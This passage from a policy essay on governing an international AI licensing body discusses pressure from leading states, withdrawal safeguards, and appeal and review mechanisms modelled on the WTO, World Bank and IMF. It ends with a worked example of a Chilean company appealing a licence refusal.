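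States could also turn to a rival organisation. Stone describes how the United States gained leverage by threatening to move talks among the G-7 countries to a larger or smaller group, and how trade negotiations shifted from the World Trade Organization to bilateral and regional deals. If a licensing body refused to license a Chinese company's model, Beijing might ask WAICO to approve it instead, though WAICO has no licensing power at present. Companies could then apply to whichever body was more lenient, which would give each body a reason to relax its rules.

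Rivalry may also make informal favours harder to obtain. Verdier's *The dilemma of informal governance* examined two centuries of security cooperation and found that states used informal instruments more freely when great-power alignments were loose, as after the Cold War, than when they were rigid. Stone likewise expects more formal, transparent rules when several states can manipulate an organisation. An American official who asked the licensing body for a quiet exception would have to expect China to find out and ask for one too. The two governments could still agree to overlook each other's projects, and then neither would have a reason to expose the other.

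### Should leading states have extra control?

The best argument for giving leading states and firms extra control is that, without them, a licence would bind none of the developers that matter. Only five to ten companies are likely to need one, and most of them are American or Chinese. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that a major power can withdraw from an agreement when its policy changes, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. It can also block enforcement, as Russia did in the Security Council after the OPCW found Syria in violation. If leading states will bend the rules anyway, an open veto or exemption at least lets everyone see when they use it.

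Suppose developers around the world plan ten dangerous training runs in a year. A body with equal votes might control one if neither leading state joined. A body that got both to join by letting each exempt one run would control eight. Most countries would be safer with the second body, unless the two exempted runs were the most dangerous. Governments would most want to exempt those runs.

However, a captured body may lose the compliance of its other members. Stone thinks the IMF has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world because it has become so tilted towards American preferences. Members that regarded an AI body as an American instrument might stop enforcing its import bans or let unlicensed developers use their data centres. For now, this would weaken the body less than losing a leading state would, because most members have no frontier developer. It would matter more if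 cheaper training allowed companies in many countries to build dangerous models.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply the chip industry with machines or components that American and Chinese companies cannot easily replace, so they could refuse to supply countries outside the body. But these governments depend on the United States for security, and the Dutch have restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China under American pressure. So far, the United States has used this leverage more effectively than the suppliers have used it against a leading state.

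Members could also reserve benefits for each other, such as market access, advanced chips and the results of safety research. A company whose home state left would then lose customers, and might lobby its government to rejoin. This works best when the members are a large market and can buy good models from other countries. If the departing state has the best models, banning them also harms the members' own businesses, and some governments would be tempted to break the ban.

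The body still needs the leading states, but these replies give the other members some bargaining power. The participation argument justifies concessions on matters over which a leading state would actually leave, such as the secrecy of model weights or inspections near military sites. It does not justify a veto over a qualified Indian or French company's licence application, because neither the United States nor China would be likely to give up inspections of its rival over that licence.

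### Safeguards against threats and pressure

**Notice periods** give the remaining members time to respond to a withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice. That is too short for AI, because a government could secretly prepare a large training run and start it soon after giving notice. A year would give the other members time to restrict chip exports and replace lost dues, but it would also give the departing state a year to demand concessions for staying. The licensing treaty could reduce this advantage by suspending the state's vote on rule changes as soon as it gives notice, while keeping its duties in force.

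**Obligations that survive withdrawal** would stop a state from joining to obtain chips or secrets and then leaving with them. Chips bought under the treaty could stay subject to inspection for their working lives, and former members could remain bound to protect what their inspectors had learned. A government that has left may refuse to comply, as the United States did when it failed to pay its final WHO dues. The remaining members could then cut off its supply of new chips and spare parts, which would hurt more each year as its existing chips wore out. The cutoff would have little effect on a state that made its own chips.

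**Requiring named states to ratify** before the treaty takes effect would prevent members from setting up a body without the leading states, but it would also let each named state block the treaty without voting against it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force 30 years after its adoption, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. A licensing treaty could name only those two, but each would then have a veto over the body's existence. Founders could instead let the treaty take effect once one leading state and most of the main chip suppliers had ratified it. The other leading state would then have a reason to join, though China, if it were the one left out, might see the body as a hostile alliance.

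**Fixed terms** did not protect Bustani, because the Chemical Weapons Convention had no rules on removing a director. A licensing treaty should list the grounds for dismissal and require both a finding by an independent panel that one of them applies and the votes of two thirds of all members. Abstaining would then no longer help the state that wanted the director out. A single term of six or seven years would also remove the director's incentive to please large members before reappointment. Members might have to keep a poor manager for years, but they could have outside auditors check the accounts and let the board transfer financial duties to a deputy, while the director kept authority over inspections and licences.

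**Coalitions of middle powers** could keep an organisation going when a leading state threatens it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence because the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI systems. Countries with technical skill and ties to both could run audits or certify results that neither rival would accept from the other. Middle powers could also promise in advance to cover a departing member's dues. This would be expensive at the UN, where the United States and China together supply 42 percent of the regular budget (GZERO Media, *The UN's "major donor syndrome"*, 2026). For a licensing body that spends $100 million a year, replacing a 22 percent share would cost ten middle powers $2.2 million each.

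Such coalitions are hard to hold together because a leading state can pressure each government separately. In 2002 India and many European countries voted with the United States to remove Bustani, and most of the states that might have defended the OPCW's independence abstained. If governments publicly committed to a coalition and put the money in a shared account before any dispute, they would find it harder to back out under pressure from the United States or China.

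## Appeals, published reasons and outside review

Vote caps, ranked board seats, secure dues, directly employed inspectors, publicly approved standards and centrally assigned tests are all safeguards that apply before a licensing body decides. Some bad decisions will still be made, whether because of pressure from a minister or an inspector's honest mistake. Afterwards, a refused company can appeal, people harmed by a decision can complain, and an evaluator can examine years of decisions together.

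Appeals and outside review depend on published reasons. A company that is told only that it was refused a license cannot show that staff misread a test, and nobody else can compare its case with another. National practice is a poor model. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that a handful of American executives and officials settle high-stakes questions about AI in private meetings, without political accountability.

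### Appeals at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) once had an unusually strong appeal system. A government that thought another had broken trade rules could take the dispute to a panel, and either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. The body had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Appointments needed consensus, so the United States could stop them by objecting, and the body shrank as its members' terms ended. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding two-stage process since 11 December 2019, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting* (2026). A government that loses before a panel can appeal to a body with no members, which diplomats call an appeal "into the void", and the panel's ruling then has no legal force.

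On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Washington argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Reviewers can overstep, and WTO members had no easy way to correct the Appellate Body. They can adopt a binding interpretation of the rules by a three-quarters majority, but in practice they look for consensus. Still, blocking appointments went well beyond the complaint, because it also removed appeals in cases where nobody accused the judges of inventing anything.

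Some WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in 2020 as a substitute. They agree in advance to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration and accept the result. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a standing pool of ten, normally have 90 days to rule. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 62 WTO members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). That count includes the EU and each of its 27 member states separately. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) also lists China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom as participants, but not the United States, India or South Korea.

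The MPIA, the substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, works quickly when governments use it. In a dispute between the EU and China over patent lawsuits, the panel took more than two years, from January 2023 to April 2025. The MPIA arbitrators issued their award on 21 July 2025, about three months after the panel's findings, according to JD Supra's *EU v China*. However, both sides must be MPIA members, and the United States never joined. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. If Brazil wins, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to hear appeals for years.

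Rulings by an appeals panel at an AI licensing body would be easier to carry out than those of the WTO's panel. The panel would rule on the body's own decisions, not on a government's trade policy, so the body's staff could carry out a ruling without asking the losing state to change its laws. But if appointments needed consensus, a leading state could disable the panel by blocking them, as happened at the WTO. To prevent this, the treaty could let judges serve until a successor arrives and require any seat still empty after 60 days to be filled by lot from a list that members drew up earlier. Governments would also need a lawful way to correct a panel that overstepped. For example, the same double majority that changes the licensing criteria could overturn the panel's interpretation of a rule for future cases.

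### Complaints at the World Bank

Appeals do not correct excessive leniency, because a company that wrongly receives a licence has no reason to challenge it. Others must therefore be able to complain. The World Bank was the first international organisation to allow this through an independent body. Its three-member Inspection Panel investigates complaints from communities that say they were harmed because the Bank broke its own policies. The Conversation's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (2026) reports 186 complaints since 1994, or roughly six a year, about projects in 56 countries. In the year to June 2025, the Panel handled eight new requests and registered six, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

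The Panel checks whether a complaint is eligible and recommends whether to investigate, and the Bank's Board decides. In April 2026 the Board approved an investigation of a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and accepted the Panel's advice not to investigate a project to cut emissions in Indonesia, according to the Inspection Panel's news list. Even if the Panel finds a breach, it cannot stop the project or order compensation. The Bank's managers write an action plan, which the Board approves, and report on their own progress twice a year. The Panel publishes these reports, including the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025), so outsiders can at least see which promises remain unfulfilled.

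The Bank is considering whether to merge its accountability bodies, and a task force published a draft report in March 2026. A merger might make it simpler to complain, but the Bank would also be redesigning the bodies that review it.

An AI body could borrow the Panel's central idea, that complainants need only show that officials broke their own rules. Scientists could then complain that staff had skipped a required test for deception, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. The body would need to let a wider range of people complain, since a dangerous model could harm people in any country and they may want to act before it does. Its reviewers should also be able to order a new test without the board's permission, which the Bank's reviewers cannot do.

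### The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office

Favouritism may be invisible in any single case. The IMF set up its Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) in 2001 to study the Fund's work as a whole. The IEO's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) lists unequal treatment of members, which the Fund calls a lack of "evenhandedness", as one of five recurring problems. City AM's *IMF biased towards its richer members says auditor* reports that developing countries found it hard to trust that the Fund's advice was unbiased.

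The finding led the Fund's Board to approve a framework in 2016 for dealing with members' concerns about unequal treatment, and in 2017 staff reported on progress with all five problems. But the Independent Evaluation Office later noted in *Enhancing clarity of principles for engagement* that the framework left open "important questions" about its application.

The same complaint has come up over very large loans. The Fund is supposed to apply stricter conditions when a country borrows more than the usual limit. In 2010 it relaxed one of these conditions to lend to Greece, and it withdrew the exemption in January 2016. Later that year the IEO concluded that the Fund's handling of Greece, Ireland and Portugal had "helped create the perception that the IMF treated Europe differently", as quoted in The Independent's *Embarrassment for Christine Lagarde and IMF*. The IEO examined the policy on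 large loans again in December 2024 and found that it had not held these loans to a substantively higher standard than ordinary ones, and that improvised responses to prominent cases had created a perception of unfairness, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over optimism* (2025).

A perception of unfairness does not prove unfairness, and the IEO cannot reverse a loan even if the unfairness is real. By the time it reported on Greece, the government had been under the loan conditions for six years. Its criticism has most effect when the Fund is already about to revise a policy. The Bretton Woods Project's *IEO’s fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) explains that the IEO timed its evaluation of fiscal advice, published in December 2025, to inform a wider review of how the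 Fund monitors economies. A licensing body could do the same by requiring an outside evaluation six months before each scheduled revision of its criteria, and a public answer to every recommendation before members vote.

### A citizens' assembly

Governments appoint the judges, panel members and evaluators in all these systems. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

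The essay compares the AI race to a "stag hunt". Hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds everyone for days, but if one of them doubts the others and leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. The essay argues that Washington and Beijing would both prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but neither trusts the other to keep to it. Each needs evidence that the other is complying, and an observer both trust. Evaluators who are invited by the companies and judge them against the companies' own thresholds cannot fill that role for a rival government. The argument fails if either government would rather win the race than share a slowdown, since better information would not then change its choice.

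Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that citizens' assemblies are too slow and lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical incident, and that briefing them could spread dangerous information. Xiyue considers them better suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and judging afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. Such an assembly could tell a licensing body what to aim for and later examine its record, while engineers tested the models.

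Choosing an assembly by lot is harder for the whole world than for one country. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites nearly 600 precedents for such assemblies, counted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If 1,000 people were drawn in proportion to world population, about 178 would come from India, 172 from China and 42 from the United States, while a country of four million would average one seat for every two assemblies. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. An authoritarian government could also intimidate its citizens before they voted, and whoever chose the expert speakers could steer the discussion.

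A global assembly's weakest point may be its lack of authority. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes a series of consultations ending in such an assembly. It compares the resulting principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. A licensing treaty could give an assembly somewhat more power by requiring the board to respond publicly to the assembly's recommendations within 90 days. A leading state could still refuse to comply, but its refusal and its reasons would be on record.

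### One application from start to finish

The treaty requires a licence for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Suppose a company in Chile, which has no frontier developer, wants a licence for a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The time limits below are illustrative. They are short because a model can fall behind its rivals within months.

| Day | Step | What the body publishes | Who may challenge it, and for how long |
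|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Application | Applicant, size of the run, criteria in force that day | Applicant, if staff later apply different criteria: 7 days after learning of it |
| 10 | Choice of evaluators | Names, past employers, method of selection | Applicant or any member state, over a conflict of interest: 7 days |
| 60 | Tests | What each test measured, the result, any access the applicant refused | Applicant, over errors: 10 days |
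| 80 | Decision | Finding on each criterion, and all contacts with governments or rivals about the case | Applicant: 30 days. Others with specific evidence of danger or a broken procedure: 60 days |
| 170 at the latest | Ruling on the applicant's appeal | Ruling, with secret passages summarised | Either side, if new evidence shows fraud: one year |
| After any licence | Operation | Inspection results and safety incidents | People harmed or at risk: two years after learning of it |
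| Every year | Overall record | Approvals, refusals, conditions and waiting times for all applicants | Any member state or independent researcher may ask the evaluator to examine a pattern: 90 days |

On day 80 the staff refuse the licence because they conclude that thieves could steal the model. An independent team hired to break into the company's systems had succeeded once in five attempts. The company appeals on day 105. It accepts the test result but claims that the body treated an American company more leniently five months earlier.

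If the log of contacts shows that an American official telephoned the head of licensing on day 70, the panel can ask what they discussed. It can't learn from the log about a conversation that nobody recorded, so the treaty should allow staff to be dismissed for failing to log a contact. Staff could still conceal contacts, so the panel also needs evidence that doesn't depend on their honesty.

### Comparing the case with an incumbent's

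The appeals panel can obtain the American company's file, which the Chilean company may not see. It finds the following:

| | Chilean company | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training run | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Successful break-ins | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Evidence that staff are trustworthy | Inspectors' own interviews | Company's summary |
| Requests for more information | 9 | 2 |
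| Time to decision | 80 days | 45 days |
| Result | Refused | Licensed, with 90 days to repair the fault |

The panel would ignore differences that the criteria treat as irrelevant, such as nationality and reputation, and look for a relevant one that could explain the results. The American company's larger training run should, if anything, have made the staff stricter with it. Perhaps the intruders reached the model's weights in Chile but only an office email server in the United States. That would justify different decisions, provided the staff had written it down at the time, because an explanation that first appears during the appeal deserves less trust.

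As a further check, the panel could remove names and countries from both files and give them to inspectors who had worked on neither. If these inspectors would treat the two companies alike, the original staff probably did not apply the criteria evenly. But frontier developers are so few that an experienced inspector might recognise one from the size of its computers.

When the panel finds unequal treatment, it still has to work out which decision was wrong. If 90 days for repairs was reasonable, the Chilean company should get the same offer. If the American licence was too lenient, the panel should reopen it rather than approve a second unsafe project for the sake of fairness. The panel should normally send a faulty decision back for different staff to redo by a deadline, since judges are no better placed than inspectors to certify a model.

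An annual evaluator could look for the same pattern across all cases, though small numbers limit what statistics can show. If incumbents made eight applications in a year and late entrants made four, and the body refused two at random, both refusals would fall on late entrants about 9 percent of the time. Three such years in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 times. Even that would not prove bias, because newcomers may have weaker security. The evaluator would still have to compare the files of companies with similar test results.

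### Delay, secrecy and wealthy appellants

Technical appeals can take years. The European Patent Office had 2,220 of them pending at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025 of the Boards of Appeal*, and 234 had waited more than two years, down from 729 a year earlier. An AI body would have far fewer cases, so a 60-day limit for rulings is realistic if enough judges are available.

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the judges miss it. Granting the licence automatically would reward the company for making the case complicated, while letting the refusal stand with no further step would reward the body for being slow. The refusal should remain in force, because starting a dangerous training run is harder to undo than delaying a safe one, but the case should pass to reserve judges, who would have 20 more days to decide it. A challenge to a licence already granted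 should not stop the licensed work unless the panel finds a serious and immediate danger. Otherwise, rivals would file complaints just to delay each other.

Some evidence cannot be public. A test report might explain how a model helps to make a pathogen, and a comparison of two applicants could reveal one company's methods to the other. Judges with security clearance could hear such evidence in private, and an independent lawyer with the same clearance could argue for the applicant without revealing the evidence to it. The World Bank Group faces a similar problem when it punishes companies for fraud. In December 2025 it amended its rules for cases involving its investment insurance arm to cover requests to withhold evidence from the accused, according to its Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026).

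Confidential panels could also hide their own favouritism. Drawing judges by lot, as the MPIA does, makes it harder for a state to arrange a friendly panel. If two judges in a pool of ten came from leading states, both would sit on the same panel of three about 7 percent of the time. The panel should publish which criterion decided the case and how many judges agreed, even when it cannot publish the evidence.

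Rich companies could use appeals to exhaust the licensing body. If each appeal cost the body $1 million and ten companies brought three a year, it would spend $30 million, nearly a third of the $100 million budget in the earlier example. Staff who foresaw this might approve a doubtful model to avoid an appeal, so a company with good lawyers could benefit without filing one. The body could reduce the burden by allowing only one appeal per decision, setting strict page limits and excluding new evidence that the company could have supplied earlier. It should also pay for its defence from a separate fund, so that it doesn't have to cut inspectors whenever a company appeals.

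A flat filing fee would deter small companies more than large ones. If the fee were instead 0.01 percent of annual spending on AI, a company spending $20 billion would pay $2 million and one spending $1 billion would pay $100,000. The body could refund the fee to anyone who wins an appeal. The Chilean company would still need lawyers who understand both the treaty and the tests, and most such lawyers would probably work for its larger rivals. Developing countries faced the same problem at the WTO, where a separate legal centre gives them subsidised advice and represents them in disputes. A similar centre for licence applicants would need its own secure funding, so that the licensing body could not cut the budget of the lawyers who challenge it.
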